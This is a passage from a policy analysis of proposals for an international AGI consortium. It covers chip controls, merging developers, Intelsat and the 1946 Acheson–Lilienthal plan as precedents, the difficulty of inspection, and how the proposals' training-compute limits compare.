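Belfield provides for these powers elsewhere in the same paper, in a proposed Secure Chips Agreement. Every advanced chip would have a unique identifier and be listed in a register. A chain of custody would show who was responsible for each chip at each point, and the last recorded holder would be to blame if it went missing. Inspectors would audit sellers and data centres at random, which should be enough because a frontier training run needs so many chips. Later chips might confirm their own location or stop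 working without regular approval. Members would withhold chips from non-member states, including any that set themselves up as unregulated "compute havens". The agreement would also prohibit members from using their advanced chips for excessively risky training runs. Belfield suggests that joining it might be a condition of joining the partnership. His buyers' monopoly would therefore operate within a system of export bans, inspections and limits on training.

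A milder version might use the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's. Manufacturers would supply the partnership first and sell others whatever was left. Others would get nothing only if the partnership ordered a manufacturer's entire output, and the partnership would have priority only because the law compelled manufacturers to give it.

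Controlling sellers is still easier than controlling developers, because supervising a handful of factories takes less work than watching every large data centre. By Belfield's count, many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the nuclear goods that supplier states control has between 6 and 59. Easier supervision is the best argument for chip control, and it still applies if the control is openly called a prohibition.

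Belfield's plan is weak because it depends on nobody else learning to make competitive chips. He described China's efforts to build its own supply chain as unsuccessful, but he was writing in 2024, and his plan wouldn't give China much reason to stop trying. He thinks including an adversary would create too great a risk of espionage and theft. China therefore couldn't get a share of the results by complying, even though a US company that had refused to join could still change its mind.

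### Absorbing the existing developers

Belfield expects the remaining companies to join the partnership voluntarily, for the chips and a share of the profits. He considers nationalisation very unlikely. Paying the market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking the companies for less would meet strong legal and political opposition. Much of the staff's pay is in shares, and technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Cutting these companies off from the profits of AI could therefore bring down the whole market. The government would also have to run the companies it took over, and American governments have had little practice running large state enterprises for decades. A merger of all the leading developers would ordinarily breach competition law, which Belfield doesn't discuss, so governments would have to grant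 an exemption.

Each company that joins a voluntary merger makes independence more valuable to those that haven't. The last hold-out would be the only option for customers who wanted a frontier model on their own terms, investors who wanted to own part of one, and researchers who didn't want to work for governments. If the merged project then slowed down for safety, the hold-out could overtake it. A hold-out that had been one of five equal companies could do so within about six months.

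Some of the merged project's own staff might want to leave. Belfield writes that protecting the project against foreign spies would mean working in cramped, windowless rooms without personal phones, answering questions about money and sexual preferences, and getting permission to travel to conferences. He expects this to hurt recruitment and retention severely and to slow research. Forethought is more optimistic, and thinks the best American researchers might accept such rules in an international project, though they would be reluctant to do so for their own government alone. That may be true of some of them, but a few dozen who disagreed could found a competitor if they had a rich backer and no law prohibited it.

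The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, avoids the hold-out problem by not asking for the companies' consent. The American president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the companies trailing the leader and give the leader most of their computing power. The companies stop because the government orders them to, and the transfer of their chips is part of that order. This forecast goes further than Belfield's reading of the Act, in which it serves mainly to put government orders first. The Chinese developer in the story carries on regardless, and the United States still has to reach a deal with China.

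Forethought's project would contract the work out to one or more of the companies rather than merge them. Forethought's note mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. If only one won the contract, the others would stop frontier training because their governments, as members of the project, had promised to prevent it.

### Rewarding states that stay out

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so even the most ambitious prohibition has to rely on promises or threats to influence other states. Forethought, which has thought more than most about what to promise, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could join later but would not be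 a founder, because Forethought also wants China to join.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. Half the project's chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founders could shut down the data centres. The encrypted parameters of the project's models would be divided among the founders.

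A non-member country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission and hasn't attacked a member, for instance by cyberattack. It then receives a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that loses its good standing is excluded from all AI-related trade. Full members also get the right to buy frontier chips, which implies that non-members don't have that right, even in good standing.

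The offer may not persuade a state that could refuse it. If every country qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's population, would receive about 0.9% of the shares. That could be an enormous sum if AGI is as productive as Forethought expects, since even $5 trillion in yearly profits would bring China around $45 billion. But a government that believes AGI will decide the balance of power is unlikely to leave AGI to the United States in exchange for 0.9% of the shares. China could also become a member and buy some of the 23%, which would give it votes, but the United States could still decide most questions on its own.

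The threat is also weakest against the countries most able to train a frontier model themselves. Losing access to foreign AI would badly hurt a country with no AI of its own, but it couldn't have trained a frontier model anyway. A country with its own chips, developers and customers would lose much less. The offer might well work on countries in between, such as France, India or a Gulf state with money and cheap energy, and it would discourage them from renting their data centres to a hold-out. The penalty would grow over time. Once AI does most of the world's work, exclusion from trade in AI products might mean exclusion from most trade, but by then the hold-out may have caught up.

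In Forethought's summary, the project's members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is slightly more lenient and lets a member train above the limit if the project approves and supervises the run. Forethought's proposal can do without a ban on non-members only because it has one for members, whose companies are currently the main competitors.

Under the draft's voting rules, ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The summary also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty leaves out that condition. If companies bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 shares, or 67.5%, and could decide alone which countries were in good standing. The list of major decisions doesn't mention approving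 a member's outside training or changing the limit. Unless the members treated these as questions of enforcement, the United States could use its simple majority to let its own companies compete with the project.

The author has become less sure that an international AGI project is desirable at all, according to another footnote in the newsletter version. One reason is that ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI systems that do what people intend. If that happens, the case for a monopoly becomes weaker, with or without a ban.

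### How Intelsat lost its monopoly

The original Intelsat is a useful test because it had most of the features Forethought wants for an AGI version. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's early history as a success. The United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a system alone, but it chose to build one with its allies, mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. The partners signed interim agreements in 1964, launched the first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never have less than 50.5%, but important decisions needed some allied votes. Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade.

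The interim agreements' restriction on separate regional systems seems to have been weaker than the ban Forethought describes. According to Schwartz's *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (1986), the Europeans wanted any country to be free to build its own system if its national interest required it, and the negotiations stalled. The negotiators got past the problem by praising a single global system in the preamble, limiting the agreements to five years, and telling each other in conversation that members would use only Intelsat's satellites. The telecommunications economist Marcellus Snow points out that members could easily give Intelsat exclusive rights at the time because credible competition was unlikely.

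Competition with Intelsat became realistic sooner than expected. Engineers had thought that a worldwide system might need between twenty and fifty satellites in low orbits and a large network of ground stations to track them. The first Intelsat satellite showed that three would be enough if they orbited at 22,300 miles, where a satellite stays above the same point on earth. That made a worldwide system much cheaper to build, including for a rival. Better training methods may similarly reduce what it would cost a hold-out to compete with an AI consortium.

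When the members negotiated a permanent treaty, the United States asked for a ban under which members would promise not to build, join or use any other satellites for international public telecommunications. France led the opposition, partly because American companies were getting most of the contracts. Article XIV(d) of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) instead required a member that planned to use separate satellites for such services to provide information and consult the Assembly, in which every member state had one vote. The aim was to avoid technical interference and "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly had six months to reply, and its findings were only recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

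Article XVI let the Assembly treat a member that ignored its obligations as having withdrawn from Intelsat. But the obligation was to consult, so on a plain reading a member could ask for the Assembly's opinion, disregard it and stay. Schwartz reports that Intelsat's director general thought members might also have a general duty not to defeat the organisation's purpose, which shows that the article itself gave him little to rely on.

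In practice, nobody had to defy the Assembly. Schwartz counts six separate international systems that had gone through the procedure by the mid-1980s, including a European network, an Arab one and an Indonesian one that served its neighbours. Intelsat found that none of them would do it significant harm. That may have been right, but many of the members who judged these systems also owned or wanted one, so they had little reason to set a strict precedent.

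The most important breach came from the United States, the founder that had wanted the ban. On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required international satellite systems separate from Intelsat. Five American companies had applied to run such systems, including PanAmSat, which wanted to connect the United States with Latin America. Intelsat had campaigned against the decision in Washington for two years and urged other members to block new systems, according to *The New Cable-TV Act*, an article written soon afterwards. In July 1985 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, gave conditional approval. PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988.

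The new companies did not enter every market at once. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a study by the US Congress's auditors, found that the American regulator had at first barred them from carrying calls to and from the public telephone network, to protect Intelsat. In many other countries, the telephone authority that part-owned Intelsat also decided who could use a rival's satellites. According to satellite companies, some authorities licensed only ground stations that worked with Intelsat, while others charged prohibitive fees or refused to provide radio frequencies. What remained of the monopoly thus depended mostly on governments refusing permission to competitors, and only a little on the treaty's duty to consult.

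Even this didn't protect the telephone business, because the main competition there came from a different technology, fibre-optic cables, which carried calls without the echo and delay of a satellite link. The cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Forethought attributes the change to competition and to the end of the Cold War, after which the United States had less reason to use satellites to win friends.

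Some of this history doesn't carry over to AI. A rival satellite cost Intelsat money, but it didn't make Intelsat's own satellites dangerous or force it to launch them before they were ready. Intelsat's members could let competitors in when they no longer needed the monopoly, and their citizens got cheaper calls. If an AI consortium exists to prevent a disaster, one careless competitor could still cause that disaster. "Significant economic harm" would be the wrong test for such a consortium, and a national security exemption would leave out the training runs that other states fear most.

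Intelsat also had advantages that an AI project won't have. A foreign satellite company could serve a country only if that country gave it frequencies and allowed ground stations, whereas a developer with the chips it needs can train a model without permission from anyone abroad. The Soviet Union was behind in satellite communications and had little reason to compete for international calls, since most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. Its Intersputnik system, set up in 1971, stayed small. China is a much stronger competitor in AI. Forethought lists other differences, such as the greater military importance of AGI and America's greater dependence on allies for chips, and concludes that the Intelsat model still holds. It may hold as a way of getting governments to found a joint project quickly, but Forethought leaves enforcement for others to work out, and Intelsat's history offers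 little guidance on that.

Intelsat's monopoly deserves some weight as a precedent because it lasted more than ten years, longer than some consortia would need. But hardly anyone else could have built a system at the time, and governments were withholding licences from those who tried. In AI, several companies can already do the work a consortium would do, so the consortium would have to begin by taking that ability away from them.

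### Which of the substitutes are bans

The four substitutes can be sorted by whether they would still hold back a determined rival if no government compelled anyone to do anything.

| Substitute | What happens to someone who refuses | Effect without state compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Outspending | Carries on with a smaller model | A delay, of about ten months for a tenfold lead |
| Exclusive chip purchase | Uses old, resold or foreign chips | A delay until those chips are sufficient |
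| Merger by consent | Competes with the merged project | A delay, and a stronger position for the hold-out |
| Merger by order | Loses its chips or has to close | None, because the order is the prohibition |
| Benefits for staying out | Loses AI trade and access to chips | Little, because members must forbid the trade |

A consortium that needs to keep its monopoly for only months could outspend its rivals or merge with them voluntarily instead of relying on a ban. Exclusive purchasing and offers of benefits can preserve a monopoly for years only if governments forbid sales, exports or trade, in which case they amount to prohibitions on the hold-out's suppliers and customers.

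The indirect forms can be much broader than a ban, though a drafter might prefer them because they sound milder and legislators may accept a trade measure more readily than a ban on research. If only the consortium can buy the newest chips, a hospital that wants them for reading scans has to wait for old ones, as does a company that only wants to run existing models for its customers. A law that forbids training above a stated limit affects neither. A developer also knows exactly what such a law forbids and can challenge it in court, whereas a company whose chip order goes unfilled may never find out whether it broke a rule.

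## Checking how much policing joint ownership saves: the atomic plan of 1946

Even if a joint project needs a legal ban on outside development, one can argue that the ban will be easy to police. If nobody outside the consortium may do frontier training, inspectors only have to detect that someone is doing it, without working out what they are training or why. A group of American officials, scientists and businessmen made this argument about atomic energy in early 1946.

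### Why inspection looked hopeless

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee passed the work to a board of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the board's physicist, and the other three members were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. In March they published the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

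Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started from the popular idea that governments would promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The board unanimously rejected this idea, mainly because most of the steps toward a power station are also steps toward a bomb. A government could mine uranium, process it and run reactors for years without breaking its promise, so inspectors would have to find out what it intended to do with the results.

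That would take many inspectors. The board cited an estimate of 300 for a single plant that separated uranium by diffusion. They would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, since they couldn't look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The board doubted that anyone so capable would want the job, which it compared to enforcing Prohibition. Each inspection would also cast doubt on a government's honesty in front of its own citizens, and any government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

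Barnard and colleagues still considered inspection vital to any system. They wanted to know what else a treaty would need to make inspection manageable.

### Owning the dangerous work

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would do all the dangerous work itself. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of a bomb-maker's three problems, which are getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from that. The Authority alone would be allowed to:

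- prospect for, mine and refine uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enrich uranium
- run the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
- do research on atomic explosives

The Authority would own or lease the mines, and it would own the refineries, stockpiles and large production plants. Under fairly light supervision, states and companies could do the rest, including medical work with radioactive tracers and running small research reactors and eventually some power stations. The Authority would lease out "denatured" fuel for the reactors, containing a substance meant to make it useless for bombs. The board thought a government that diverted the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

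If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to follow the ore to learn whether it is being misused. If countries must leave mining to the Authority, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal", as Barnard and colleagues put it. Other governments can then treat a country's mine as a warning, whatever explanation its owner gives, without waiting to see where the ore goes. The same applies to a reactor that makes plutonium. The board argued that detecting a prohibited operation is far easier than detecting violations at a lawful one.

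The board also expected ownership to help in less obvious ways. The Authority could design its plants so that auditors could easily spot missing material, and it could leave a deposit in the ground if the output would be hard to track. Its engineers would notice anything odd when they visited licensed reactors to give advice. It would do its own research, even on explosives, and so learn about new routes to a bomb before anyone could use them in secret. Governments would have less to fear from one another because they would no longer be competing for ore.

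All this depended on three facts about uranium. Nobody could make a bomb without it, rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, and it had few commercial uses at the time. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

### What Baruch added

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the board's argument that any dangerous work outside the Authority would be an unmistakable warning. But he wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with penalties the treaty would fix in advance. The offences included having a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work and running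 a dangerous project without its licence. Individuals could be held responsible, as at the Nuremberg trials.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so Baruch insisted that none of them should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He was worried about time, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

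The board had dealt with seizure differently, by proposing that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs and could respond as they saw fit. The board didn't expect the Authority to defend a plant against the host country's army, and thought a UN guard could be little more than a token.

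*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, recounts that Acheson and other critics considered the veto, which Baruch wanted to abolish, almost irrelevant. If the control system broke down, they argued, cooperation at the UN would break down with it, and voting rules would make little difference. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that the other signatories would be free to act against a violator anyway, even by declaring war. The critics were right that abolishing the veto wouldn't give anyone the means to punish a great power, but Baruch was also right that the board had left the response to a violation vague. An AI treaty would likewise need to specify how its signatories would respond to a violation.

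Baruch also weakened the ownership that the board's argument depended on. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry. In his speech he was less definite, saying that the Authority would have "dominion" over uranium and that the form of control would vary from one deposit to another. But wherever a private mine remained lawful, inspectors would again have to check where its ore was going. This would make the first violation in the chain harder to recognise, even though Baruch was also adding penalties.

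### The Soviet answer and the end of the talks

Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a ban on atomic weapons. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time, his draft required states to outlaw the production and use of the weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws with severe penalties within six. It included no international owner and kept the Security Council veto. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have had to disarm before it knew whether anyone else was building them.

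American critics complained that each government would be left to punish its own violators. Gromyko denied this at a private meeting on 31 July and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, another newspaper report. But the Soviet Union and the United States could each have vetoed any sanctions against itself. Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could never guarantee security. The board had made a similar point, but it had concluded that governments must give up the dangerous work, whereas Gromyko wanted them to keep it and trust one another.

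In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for any of several reasons. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The order of steps was also a problem, because Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave anything up. Wallace compared this to asking the Soviet Union to show the only two cards it held, its ore reserves and the state of its research.

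Access to Soviet territory was the most discouraging obstacle for anyone hoping that a monopoly will need little policing. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence. The board designed its plan to need as little inspection as possible, and although it greatly reduced the amount, the plan still required more than Stalin would accept. The Authority's geologists would have needed the right to enter any region of the Soviet Union, and to return whenever new knowledge made it worth another look.

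The Authority never existed, so nobody knows whether it would have been as easy to police as the board hoped. But the board was wrong about denatured fuel. Within two weeks of publication, so many people had questioned the idea of denaturing that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, called leading scientists together to assess it, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that denaturing has never worked as the board hoped. Without it, the power stations that the board wanted to leave to states and companies would have needed much closer supervision.

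The world later tried something close to the system that the board rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects national programmes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. The results partly support the board. When Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, Iran said it was for power stations, and governments spent years arguing about its real purpose. Under the Authority, the plant would have been a violation whatever its purpose. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today, so inspecting national programmes has worked better than the board expected. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the lessons for AI, suggests that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.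 That is a reasonable reading of one case, although the case is stronger evidence about getting governments to agree than about policing them afterwards.

### An unregistered training run

Suppose inspectors discover a data centre where 20,000 H100s have been training one model for six months. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the run has used about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the treaty's limit of 10²⁶. The operator has told nobody about the run.

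Under a licensing system, anyone may train above the limit after registering the run and meeting safety conditions. The operator has clearly failed to register and can be fined. But he says the model is for designing drugs, his engineers underestimated the total, and he would have got a licence if he had asked. To find out whether this is a paperwork offence or a dangerous project, inspectors must examine the training data, the code and the abilities of the unfinished model. They need specialists to interpret what they find, and the operator's lawyers may object that all of it is a trade secret.

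Under a monopoly, only the consortium may train above the limit. Inspectors need to know how many chips are running, for how long, and whether they are training a model. The operator's excuses may reduce the penalty but don't affect whether the run has to stop.

A strict licensing law could also order every unregistered run to stop, whatever the model was for, so a secret run would be about as clear a violation as it would be under a monopoly. The monopoly's advantage is that it has no licensed developers to check. A licensing authority has to keep checking all of them, because one might describe a harmless model and train a different one, or ignore the safety conditions once the inspectors had left.

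This clarity comes from the prohibition, though, not the joint ownership. The worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues propose would make the run in the example just as plainly illegal without a consortium. Joint ownership adds a lawful place for the work to continue, and a staff who do the work themselves and can tell inspectors what to look for.

### Why chips are harder to police than uranium

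Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Private companies develop AI, it is already in use around the world, and its supply chain is harder to control without disrupting industry. These differences matter because the board's argument works only if what inspectors can see has no lawful explanation.

A uranium mine outside the Authority would have had no legitimate use, but a data centre full of AI chips has many, from reading hospital scans to running models for customers. To put chips in the same position as uranium, the consortium would have to own all of them and lease them out, so much of the computing industry would rent its chips from the consortium. If it owns only frontier training, inspectors who find a large data centre will learn no more than they would have learned from finding a mine under the system that the board rejected.

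They would then have to tell whether the chips were training a model or running one. Both use the same hardware and much the same arithmetic. Training also requires the chips to keep exchanging corrections, so an inspector who could observe the traffic between them would have some evidence. But when developers train a model by reinforcement, it spends much of the time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. A developer could run these attempts in data centres that also serve customers, and calculate the corrections somewhere else. The operator would say that the chips were serving customers, and inspectors would again have to judge whether an operation that looked lawful really was.

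Suppose a country has 40 licensed training runs and 400 large data centres that run models for customers, all of them innocent. If inspectors wrongly raise the alarm in 5% of cases, they produce 2 false alarms among the training runs and 20 among the data centres. A monopoly abolishes the licensed runs and so eliminates 2 of the 22 false alarms, or 9%. If a much better way to distinguish running from training cut the false alarm rate at the data centres to 0.5%, they would also produce 2, and the monopoly would eliminate half of the total. In 1946 hardly anybody had a use for uranium that the Authority wouldn't control, so inspectors would have had almost nothing equivalent to the data centres to check. For AI, how much policing a monopoly saves depends mostly on having a reliable test for training, which would probably require monitoring the chips themselves.

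Chips that could run models but not train them would be the AI equivalent of denatured fuel. If they existed and nobody could convert them for training, inspectors could leave most data centres alone. The board's experience is a good reason not to design a treaty around such chips before somebody has shown that they work.

The board was also confident that uranium would remain necessary for a decade or two, whatever physicists discovered. The computing power needed for a given AI model can fall much faster. With the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms assumed earlier, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today will need about 3.7 × 10²⁵ in three years. Some 5,000 H100s could do that in seven months, in a data centre that wouldn't attract much attention. The improved method might be a few pages of code, or something a researcher remembers after leaving the consortium, so there would be no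 equivalent of ore deposits to survey. The board wanted its Authority to keep revising the line between safe and dangerous work, and an AI treaty would need some way to lower its computing limit. Each reduction would prohibit work that had been lawful the year before and give inspectors more sites to check.

Stolen models are hard to trace for a similar reason. An auditor can find that plutonium is missing from a store, but a thief who copies a model's parameters leaves the original in place.

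### The policing that remains

The board's plan still left its Authority some police work. The Authority would carry out surveys and visit licensed reactors, and it might also come to suspect a site that it had no right to enter. Barnard and colleagues suggested that it could then present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the government concerned to let the inspectors in. They acknowledged that this raised many questions. The most obvious is what to do if the government refuses.

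An AI consortium would also need inspectors to do all of these jobs. They would have to look for secret data centres, check that the large lawful ones weren't being used for training, and get into sites whose governments objected. Joint ownership spares them from judging whether each outside developer's frontier model is safe, which may be the most specialised part of their work. It does much less to reduce the number of sites they have to visit, and it doesn't make a hostile government more willing to admit them.

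It also gives them something new to guard, because the country that hosts the consortium's data centre might seize it. The board wanted warnings to come early enough for other governments to respond, and in 1946 they might have had about a year between the seizure of a plant and the first bomb. If the consortium's finished model is running in the data centre, the host could use it the same day. The board's remedy was to give several countries equivalent facilities, but for the consortium that would mean keeping a copy of the model in each country, which would create more opportunities to steal it. Forethought's idea of dividing the encrypted parameters among the founders would help protect stored copies, but the parameters have to be brought together whenever somebody uses the model.

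## Writing the prohibition: what outsiders and members may not do

A monopoly makes violations easier to recognise only if the treaty defines them in terms that an inspector can check. The members might want to ban outsiders from building AGI because they fear it, but that ban would be hard to check. Hausenloy and colleagues, who want such a monopoly, admit that AGI has no agreed definition, and a developer could always say that his next model was not meant to be AGI.

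Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They instead propose a limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, and add a legal presumption. If anyone trains above the limit without authorisation, the other parties assume it is an attempt to build superintelligence. Nobody has to prove intent, just as nobody would have had to prove the purpose of a private uranium mine under the atomic plan of 1946.

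### Three limits compared

The three most specific proposals all use FLOP, but their limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

| | Hausenloy and colleagues | Forethought | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", with no figure | Only runs that need permission | From 10²² FLOP |
| Forbidden training | Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", with 10²⁴ FLOP suggested | Above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
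| Further training of existing models | No separate limit | No separate limit | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips outside monitored sites | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | At most 16 H100-equivalents per cluster |
| Who may exceed the limit | MAGIC | The project, and members it approves and oversees | Work the treaty's technical body considers safe, such as medical technology |

Each proposal sets its limits to suit its purpose. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from becoming more capable anywhere, so they set the limit below the level at which they expect danger and leave a margin in case methods improve. Forethought mainly wants to keep competitors away from the frontier, so it can allow them almost everything below it.

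Forethought would permit the new model only if overseers verify that it won't be able to "meaningfully automate AI R&D", presumably because such a model could help its owner catch up with the project. But much of AI research is programming, and customers pay for models that program well. For each training run, overseers would have to decide when a good programming model becomes a forbidden research model, which is the kind of judgement a monopoly was supposed to spare inspectors.

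### The limits in machines, money and models

At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100, the limits translate into these running times:

| Limit | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years | 79 years | 290 days |

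The cap of 16 chips makes the 10²⁴ limit hard to break in secret, because a developer who obeys the cap would need years to reach the limit. It would take five years if the chips are in use 40% of the time and the developer stores numbers in 16 bits. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume 50% use and 8-bit numbers, which let an H100 work twice as fast. Two years is short for a treaty that might have to last decades, and they accept that the cap might have to fall to 8 chips.

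Their draft also counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation. Without that rule, a developer could argue that each counts as only half of a 16-bit operation and claim twice the allowance.

The limit also determines how many organisations the treaty affects. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the thousand chips that reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month cost about $31 million, which many companies and some universities could afford, especially if they rented. The hundred thousand that reach 10²⁷ in 290 days cost about $3.1 billion, though even that barrier is falling. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that had them all and used them at the same efficiency could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks.

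In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP as appropriate to the frontier models of the time. It was already well below the largest of them, since GPT-4 had taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's estimate. Many more models have passed the threshold since then, as developers with smaller budgets have followed the leaders. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. They put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI found 33 models above 10²⁵, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶.

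Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP may already be out of date too. It is about twice the compute of Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would have passed the limit around August 2025, five months before Forethought published its draft. Epoch AI has projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Setting the limit below current practice isn't necessarily a mistake. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But companies would resist a treaty that made their next product illegal, and the consortium would have to supply their customers or explain why nobody should supply them.

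A government also can't wait until a model is released to determine whether its training exceeded the limit. When developers don't publish the details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, exactly the limit in two of the proposals, but the method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴. A government relying on that estimate would have wrongly accused the developer of exceeding the limit. The treaty therefore has to make developers report before they start training. Scher and colleagues would require them to submit the training code, the data and a compute estimate for every run above 10²² FLOP.

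All three proposals allow for lowering the limit as training methods improve. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. If the members can't agree, the old limit stays, and better training methods make a more capable model possible under it each year. A drafter could instead have the limit fall to a third of its previous level every year unless the members vote to keep it.

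### Further training, released models and running time

A developer can also improve a model without starting a large new run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for getting frontier capabilities while staying under a training limit:

- further training of a smaller model that already exists
- reuse of parts of existing models
- enlargement of a trained model
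- much more computing power when the model runs

Further training matters most because much of the work is already done in models that are free to download. In an early survey of 81 large models, Epoch AI found that almost half had downloadable parameters, and that these models were mostly trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger ones, such as Llama 3.1-405B, have since been released for download too. No treaty can recall these copies, so Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using them and try only to prevent large changes, through their lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

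That limit would still let a developer train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 billion more tokens, at six operations per parameter per token. This is a small fraction of the 15 trillion in the original run, but a developer can teach a model a new speciality with far less. Read literally, the limit also applies to each run separately, so a developer could do several in a row. Inspectors would have to approve each run above 10²² operations and could refuse the second, but the treaty would be safer if it added up all the training a model had ever received.

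Reinforcement learning needs its own rule for counting computation. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the best one. Each attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token and the training takes six, so the attempts use 200 units of computation and the training uses 6. A treaty that counted only the training step would cover 3% of the total. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run but don't specify whether the attempts count.

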